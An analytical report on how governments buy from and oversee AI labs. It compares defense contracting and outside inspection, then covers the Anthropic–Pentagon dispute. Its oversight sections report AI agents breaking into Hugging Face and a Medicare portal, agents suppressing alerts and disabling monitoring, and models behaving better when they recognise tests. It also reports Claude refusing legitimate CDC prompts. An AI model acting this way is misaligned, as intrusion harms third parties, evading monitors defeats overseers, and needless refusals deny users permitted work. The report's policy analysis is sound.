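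The program office also tried paying Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, for better results. Between 2020 and 2023 it paid more than $114 million of about $269 million in available incentive fees, while readiness and supply rates generally stagnated or got worse. The contract let the two sides adjust the measured rates for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that the armed services had put off. GAO thought the reasons looked valid under the contract, but in 19 of 39 periods adjusting the readiness rate moved the company into a higher payment band. Officials told GAO that the company had a lot of leverage in negotiations and that the services were asking for more than contractors considered possible. American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* describes a similar weakness in buying the aircraft, where the two sides settled a $24.3 billion contract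 for 296 F-35s only in September 2025, when Lockheed Martin was already building them, although they had broadly agreed the unit price a year earlier.

Lockheed Martin did not cause all of these problems. The program office blames years of spending on new aircraft at the expense of spare parts and repair depots. The company told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had recently put more than $2 billion of advance funding into spare parts. The Pentagon also used to prefer that contractors maintain its weapons, so in many cases it didn't expect to need the maintenance data and didn't buy them.

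Buying all of a weapon's technical data would be a mistake, since GAO found that excessive demands raise costs and can lead companies not to bid. The timing of the request matters more. The Army tried and failed to get full data rights for the basic Stryker combat vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the maker a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition. But when it held a competition to fit a new gun to the Stryker, it scored bidders partly on the data they would provide, and it got a comprehensive set.

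Taking outsourced work back from a contractor is slow. The armed services now plan to take over most of the management of F-35 maintenance by the end of 2028, according to status notes added to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023). That will be 27 years after the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the aircraft.

### Few suppliers, and parts with only one

Losing bidders do not always survive to compete again. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) traces the fall in the number of large aerospace and defense contractors, from 51 to 5, mostly to mergers in the 1990s. It also counts the US makers of each type of weapon:

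| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Defense budgets fell after the Cold War, and new programs became rare. A firm that lost one competition often could not afford to keep its designers until the next. The Pentagon at first encouraged firms to merge. At a dinner in 1993, its leaders told company executives that many of their firms would have to merge or leave the business.

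Consolidation's effect on prices is less clear than the table suggests. The Department of Defense notes that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher program prices, and it worries more about shortages and weaker incentives to innovate. The department's count of suppliers also misses newcomers. It lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of expendable rockets in 2020, when SpaceX was already launching military satellites on partly reusable ones.

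Overcharging is easier to prove for small parts. TransDigm buys businesses that are the only makers of specialised aircraft parts. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* explains that the law does not require officials to request cost data for contracts below a certain value. Defense Daily reported that more than 95 percent of TransDigm's contracts from January 2017 to June 2019 fell below that value. Officials could still ask for the data, but the company could refuse, and the military needed the parts. An earlier audit found that six of eight buying officials had asked for cost data and that TransDigm had refused all six, according to Federal News Network, though it gave the data to the auditors.

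The first audit of TransDigm found $16.1 million of excess profit on $29.7 million of contracts, which the company eventually refunded, according to Bloomberg Law's *Defense Briefing* (2022). Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) stresses that the auditors found no breach of the pricing law by the company or the officials. The second audit, in 2021, found $20.8 million of excess profit on $38.3 million of contracts. Using a maximum profit of 15 percent, the auditors judged 150 of 152 contracts unfairly priced, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* (2021).

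TransDigm replied that it had done nothing wrong and that the auditors had made its profits look larger by dividing them by cost instead of revenue, BloombergQuint reported. If the auditors allowed 15 percent on every part, the parts cost about $15 million to make, and the profit of about $23 million was roughly 150 percent of cost but 60 percent of revenue. Both are far above the standard. The sums are tiny next to the $420 billion the Pentagon committed to contracts in 2020, but DoD OIG (2019) told Congress that the problem was not limited to TransDigm.

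Rogerson's defense of high profits only weakly justifies TransDigm's, because the company mostly buys firms that have already designed their parts. At best, an inventor might work harder in the hope of selling their firm to such a buyer.

### Two arrangements that held up better

The US Department of Energy owns the land, buildings and weapon designs at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but it pays outside organisations on a cost-plus basis to run these nuclear weapons laboratories. The operators employ the scientists and manage the work. Los Alamos and Livermore have designed the nuclear explosives for the whole US arsenal under this arrangement.

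The government can replace the operator of Los Alamos without losing the laboratory. In 2014, a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong material burst in an underground storage site in New Mexico. The Department of Energy withheld most of the operator's fee for that year, and a new group took over the laboratory in 2018. The weapon designs and most of the scientists stayed. The Pentagon cannot replace Lockheed Martin on the F-35 in this way.

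The arrangement shares the usual weakness of cost-plus contracts, and Los Alamos has had repeated security lapses. Changing the operator is less drastic than it sounds, since the University of California, which ran Los Alamos from 1943, is part of the group that runs it now. The United States has never had privately owned weapons laboratories for comparison, so the evidence that this model is better comes mainly from how long it has lasted and how rarely the government has had to give way to an operator.

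In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and paid them as they reached agreed milestones. NASA set the safety requirements and certified the spacecraft, but the companies owned them and could sell seats to others. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's first crewed flight, in June 2024, had so many thruster problems that NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts came home with SpaceX the following March. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the program.

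The fixed price did not protect NASA completely. Its inspector general found in 2019 that it had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million on top of the fixed prices, partly because it feared a gap in flights. Boeing's failure also left NASA with SpaceX as its only American way to reach the station. During a quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the company's capsule immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no replacement ready.

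The crew contracts suited a task that NASA could describe in advance and anyone could see succeed, so they are a better guide to buying a translation model than to buying one that helps plan military operations.

### What carries over to AI labs

Lockheed Martin makes roughly three quarters of its sales to the US government, while frontier labs earn most of their money from businesses and consumers. A cut in the Pentagon's budget would therefore not force the labs to merge, which weakens that warning from defense contracting. There are few frontier labs anyway, because few companies can pay for the largest training runs. The government also has less need to reward invention with production profits, because the commercial market offers a much bigger reward. But that market rewards what businesses want, which may not be what the government needs.

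Buying in, or bidding low to win a contract and raising prices later, is also less of a threat with AI labs than with defense contractors. A company that loses a fighter contract may close its production line, but a lab that loses a government contract keeps training models for other customers and can bid again the next year if the winner raises its prices. Labs do make low opening offers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies a year of their chatbots for $1. Whether that is advertising or buying in depends on how hard it is for an agency to leave once its staff rely on the product.

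Comparing a lab's prices with what its other customers pay protects the government from overcharging only if those customers can choose among rival suppliers. Only 35 percent of TransDigm's $3.8 billion in sales in 2018 were related to defense, as Federal News Network reported, but the Pentagon still overpaid because nobody else made the parts. An agency buying a general-purpose model has several suppliers to choose from, but it may have only one for a version that a lab has adapted to the agency's secret data. US law also generally exempts commercial products from the requirement to provide cost data, so officials might know even less about a lab's costs than they did about TransDigm's.

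The warning about paying for results applies even more to AI models, because an agency can only sample what a model does, while an inspector can measure a bolt against its drawing. If a model answers 10,000 test questions without a failure, the agency can be 95 percent confident that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 10,000, provided the questions resemble real use. At a million questions a month, that still allows up to about 300 failures, and possibly many more in a war very unlike the test. The F-35 office and Lockheed Martin knew how often the aircraft could fly, and they still had to negotiate over whose fault the failures were. An agency and a lab would also have to agree on whether the model had failed.

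Lock-in is the biggest difference between buying weapons and buying AI models. The Pentagon expects to fly the F-35 until 2088, so missing repair data can hurt it for decades. An agency will probably replace an AI model within a year or two, and each time it can ask for better terms while several labs still want the work, as the Army did with the Stryker's gun.

Software can still be slow to replace. According to GAO, the Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on new software to control GPS satellites before cancelling it in April 2026, and it will now upgrade the old system. A model is easier to change than what an agency builds around it. Once an agency has connected one lab's model to its databases, cleared it for secret networks and taught analysts how far to trust it, switching to another means repeating much of that work. Data rights therefore still matter, but the agency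 needs to own the connecting software, the test questions and the records of how the model has performed, rather than drawings. It should ask for these rights while the labs are still competing.

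## Can auditors and resident officials find out what a lab is doing?

An agency that keeps its own test questions and performance records can judge the model it has bought, but it learns little about the company that made it. To find out about training choices, unreleased models and accidents during testing, a government has to rely on the lab's own reports, send someone to look, or trust someone who has already looked. By late 2026 most of the outsiders working inside American labs came from private organisations that the labs had invited.

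### What each side cannot see

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. No court has tested these claims. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state. He also said every major lab had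 found the same problem.

Sometimes the lab doesn't know either. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If so, an inspector with access to everything the company knew would not have learned of the attack any sooner.

Labs know even less about what governments do with their models. The clearest evidence is a set of undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model, send a software update or switch it off. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The judge called Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance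 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

An AI company may hear about a military use of its model only through a contractor, and asking about it can damage the government's trust in the company. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael later listed this among his reasons for distrusting Anthropic, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Commanders have good reason to dislike a supplier's questions in the middle of an operation, but a supplier that is not allowed to ask has no other way to check how its model is being used.

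### Three months from the breach to the Prime Minister

The government agency Services Australia runs an online portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November after a senator asked for them.

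| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access, and neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
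| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach |

The date the agency first contacted OpenAI comes from the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

News that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health portal took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI had not found the incident, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. The message then took nine days to pass through the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining about the late notice, but he also said investigators would ask why the government's own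 systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but admits that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had some reason to wait, since its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and an early report might have been wrong. But Services Australia's staff began repairing the weakness on their server only after reading the email, and anyone else could have found it in the meantime. The delay put Australians at risk, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records and, as far as anyone knows, the delay harmed no one.

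No test of a finished product would have caught the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. A reporting deadline would have helped more. California law gives developers 15 days to report the most serious kinds of AI incident. If a similar rule had covered the breach, Services Australia would have heard about it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach.

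### How large a penalty would have to be

A deadline or a promised test matters only if breaking it costs the lab more than keeping it. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in 1968. Let G be what the lab gains by breaking a rule, a the chance that someone audits it, d the chance that the audit finds the breach, and P the penalty. A lab that cares only about money complies if

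a × d × P ≥ G

Suppose a lab can gain $50 million by skipping a promised safety test and launching early. If there is a 50% chance of an audit and a 40% chance that the audit finds the omission, the lab has a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to be at least $250 million to deter this.

Inspectors who are always present raise a to 1, which cuts the necessary penalty to $125 million even if they are no better at finding things. False accusations raise the necessary penalty. If auditors who are present only half the time also accuse one in ten of the honest labs they audit, honesty gives less protection, and the condition becomes a × (d − 0.1) × P ≥ G. The penalty then has to reach about $333 million, and an honest lab loses nearly $17 million on average to false accusations. Doubts about the government's resolve also raise the necessary penalty. If the lab thinks there is only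 an even chance that officials will impose the penalty they threaten, they have to threaten $500 million instead of $250 million.

Penalties also affect whether a lab reports its own breaches. With a penalty of $250 million and a one in five chance of discovery, keeping quiet about a breach costs the lab $50 million on average. A government that charged only $20 million for self-reported breaches would learn about more of them. A discount this large suits accidents like the Medicare breach, but a lab that broke the rule on purpose could confess, keep the $50 million it gained, and come out $30 million ahead.

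Few bodies could credibly threaten a lab with a $250 million penalty. Cancelling a contract like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, worth at most $200 million, would cost the lab less than that. Excluding a lab from defense work would cost it far more, but courts have disagreed about whether the government did so lawfully in Anthropic's case. The government also found it hard to do without the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model within weeks of declaring the company a supply chain risk. Labs that see this will take the next threat of exclusion less seriously.

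State attorneys general have more freedom because they do not depend on the lab. California's unfair competition law, which the state is using against OpenAI, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to count at least 100,000 violations to reach $250 million. That is possible when a company has misled many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer protection laws for its marketing of pelvic mesh. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales, so a company with sales of about $8.3 billion could be fined $250 million.

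Penalties also depend on detection when the lab is the one that wants compliance. Anthropic cannot audit the Pentagon's use of Claude, so it has almost no chance of detecting a violation unless a soldier, a contractor or a journalist speaks up, and no penalty in the licence can make up for that.

### What older industries learned

Governments have long inspected private companies, and their arrangements differ in who inspects and what happens when someone finds a problem.

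| Inspectors | What they can see | Who employs them, and who pays | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract auditors | A contractor's cost records | The government, from taxes | None, though officials can withhold payment |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The whole plant, at any time | The government, from fees on plant owners | Their agency can shut the reactor |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing's design work | Boeing | The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground an aircraft |
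| US and UK AI institutes | Models shortly before release, by agreement | The governments, from taxes | None |
| METR after the Hugging Face attack | Records that OpenAI agreed to share | METR, a nonprofit, from its own funders | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR; Anthropic supplies offices and hardware | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, data and staff that OpenAI approves | Their own organisations; Transluce takes no fee | None, but a board committee that sees Transluce's findings can delay a release |
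| The White House accord's auditor | For the companies to settle | An outside firm that the lab hires | None in the accord |

Contract auditors check whether a company's bills match its books, which would help a ministry verify a lab's charges under a cost-plus contract. But audits can be careless: in 2009, GAO reviewed 69 audits and related assignments by the Pentagon's contract audit agency and found serious deficiencies in 65. Even an auditor with full access to a lab's books would not learn from them whether a model had behaved badly in training.

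Nuclear inspectors have much better access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American plant, and the owner must let them into every part of it. Inspectors were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid leaking from cracked parts ate into the steel lid of its reactor. They knew that air filters kept clogging with rust, among other warning signs, but did not connect these signs to the reactor. In 2001, after cracks turned up at similar plants, the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep running until its next refuelling, and the agency agreed to a shutdown in mid-February. In March 2002 workers found a hole through about six inches of steel, where only a lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded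 that the wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the delay.

The agency had access and the power to stop work, but it still missed the damage and then hesitated. (A later section covers how inspectors come to share the outlook of the companies they inspect.) FirstEnergy's penalties were also small, a $5.45 million fine and later $28 million to avoid prosecution. But the plant stood idle for two years, which cost the company about $600 million, so it had a strong financial reason to avoid a repeat whatever the regulator did. A lab whose agent gets into somebody else's server has no such reason, because others have to deal with the damage, as Hugging Face and Services Australia did.

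The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies even more on the company it oversees. It lets Boeing's own engineers certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency could never hire enough people to replace them. This kind of delegation had a good safety record for decades. In a 2016 Boeing survey, however, 39 percent of those engineers reported feeling undue pressure. Two crashes of the 737 MAX then killed 346 people, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight control software involved. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, close to the amount in the invented example, and it came only after both crashes.

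The FAA can still stop work. After a panel blew off a 737 in flight in January 2024, the agency sent more of its own inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited 737 production to 38 a month. No American agency has the power to set a similar limit on a training run.

### Testing a model before release, and investigating after an accident

The US and British governments set up institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described working with both institutes and with the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Government testers answer to the public and can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a nonprofit lacks. But the labs give them access voluntarily, and the testers see a model when it is nearly finished.

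Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the lab monitors it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo was hoping to work inside a lab, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the facts of the attack support its main point. The early access that the US government may get under the June 2026 order has the same weakness, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

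After an accident, investigators at least know where to look. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. California's attorney general used subpoenas but, by the state's account, learned less than METR did. OpenAI could expect a technical report from METR and a lawsuit from the attorney general. The power to punish can therefore make it harder to find out what happened. But a company that can choose its investigator can also refuse to be investigated.

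### Outsiders inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The company said it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence behind its safety decisions and publish their conclusions, because it could not publish all of that evidence without helping malicious actors or competitors. It is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had received company hardware, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish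 without approval, and the company may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic has no veto over their findings.

This is a big step up from METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, when the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. An outsider who can search the company's systems may come across something nobody mentioned, instead of being limited to the subjects they think to ask about.

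OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described their roles. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo will check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

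OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, OpenAI had to approve each of them, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious because unreleased models caused the Hugging Face attack.

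Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the authority to delay a model's release. The committee could therefore act on findings that the public never sees, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

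Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations in OpenAI's new safety program seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to widen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

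Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make it harder for evaluators to get tips from staff.

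An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays it. The evaluators are small, need the labs' permission to do their main work, and often share staff and interests with the labs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He regards Goodfire's part of the program as closer to contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. METR is in a stronger position because it has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but a lab could still end its access.

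Even complete access would leave evaluators with too much to read. Suppose 80 serious incidents lie somewhere in a billion runs. An evaluator who reads a million runs chosen at random has only about an 8 percent chance of finding any of them. Evaluators therefore have to start from what the lab's own monitors have flagged, and those monitors can fail. The Associated Press reported that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that some agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off. This makes METR's plan to search OpenAI's largest training run for failures that the company's monitors missed the most useful part of the program.

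None of these evaluators works for a government. Officials who want to know what METR found at Anthropic must rely on the published report unless they persuade the company to tell them more. METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to make it wait. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

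### What the accord adds

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the White House accord of September 2026. The company sets internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor examines them, and a committee of the board reviews the results. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine says the White House was considering giving it legal force.

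The 3 December meeting set dates for the controls, the auditor and the board committee. According to CNA, the companies have until the end of December to announce how they will introduce the controls, and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards in place. Most other work done by early December came from the labs' own programs. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic also linked its METR team to the accord. If the White House accepts this work as support for the accord, each company will largely decide what an independent audit means.

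Auditors can be effective even when the company they audit pays them. Firms listed on American stock exchanges pay the accountants who examine their books, but federal law decides what the accountants must check and sets up a board to inspect their work. Congress created that board in 2002, after the auditors of the energy company Enron had approved accounts that hid its debts. The AI accord has no such board, no agreed standard and no penalty, so a lab that hires a lenient auditor risks little beyond criticism. State legislators can require outside audits by law, the approach taken in Illinois's SB 315. A statute can also define who qualifies as an auditor and set penalties for false statements, but it can't supply people able to interpret a training run, most of whom work for the labs.

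The accord gives the labs no new way to see what the government does with their models. Some evidence of that use already exists because Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores for the Pentagon's prompts. An inspector general with the right clearances could examine a sample of the high-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had followed the contract. The company would learn no secrets, and the Pentagon would not have to answer a supplier's questions during an operation. But inspectors general work for the same government, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

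## Who decides how the military may use a lab's models?

Auditors can check compliance only with terms that both sides have agreed on, and Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the terms. For about two years, Anthropic had supplied Claude on condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and by the end of September 2026 two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about how the government treated it for refusing.

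### From an accepted condition to an ultimatum

The restrictions did not trouble the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. According to the undisputed facts in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

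In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

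On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule in a memorandum instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The section containing this instruction promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Six days later Amodei emailed the Pentagon detailed proposals for guardrails. He wrote that they were based on what Anthropic knew about its models' failures and did not question the department's expertise in running operations. That month he also published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Newspapers soon reported the dispute.

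Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

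At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred every military contractor, even a caterer, from using Claude for any purpose. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed so wide a ban.

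On 2 March, after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the government's reasons, and on 3 March Hegseth signed two designations, each under a different law. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms went beyond the law, that it wanted an approval role in operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that one of its leaders had questioned a use of Claude. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, but they never signed one.

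### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government.

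| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
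| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation and the orders of 27 February are unlawful | The designation stands |

Lin based the decision on the First Amendment. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a punishment, the government has to prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Lin held that the government had failed to prove this. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern while the restrictions were in force, and Hegseth first raised one after the dispute became public. Courts usually give the government more room to react to a company's speech when the government is a customer. Lin found that a ban reaching other agencies and private companies' unrelated business went well beyond choosing a supplier, and that Anthropic would win even under the test that favors the government more.

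She also found that § 3252 covers sabotage and subversion, not a company that openly insists on a contract term. The Pentagon also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, though the Pentagon's own rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as covering things a supplier does openly. The law concerns technology whose design or operation someone may manipulate in a way that affects how it works. Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that intentions are irrelevant under the statute. MeriTalk's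 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his concern that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, so that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

The evidence that this might happen was weak. The majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, and the refusals the government stressed in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The incident shows that training can produce refusals a legitimate user does not expect. But the CDC was not using Claude Gov, and the Pentagon tests every new version of Claude on the kinds of tasks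 it plans to use it for, so it has a good chance of finding such refusals before they cause problems.

The majority also pointed to confusion over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState reported that press articles in the record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in it.

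The words "adversary" and "any person" can explain why Anthropic fits one law and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. They disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the posts of 27 February, which attacked the company's ideology, while the appeals court was reviewing a formal designation. All three appeals judges had attributed that designation to Anthropic's refusal as early as 8 April, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

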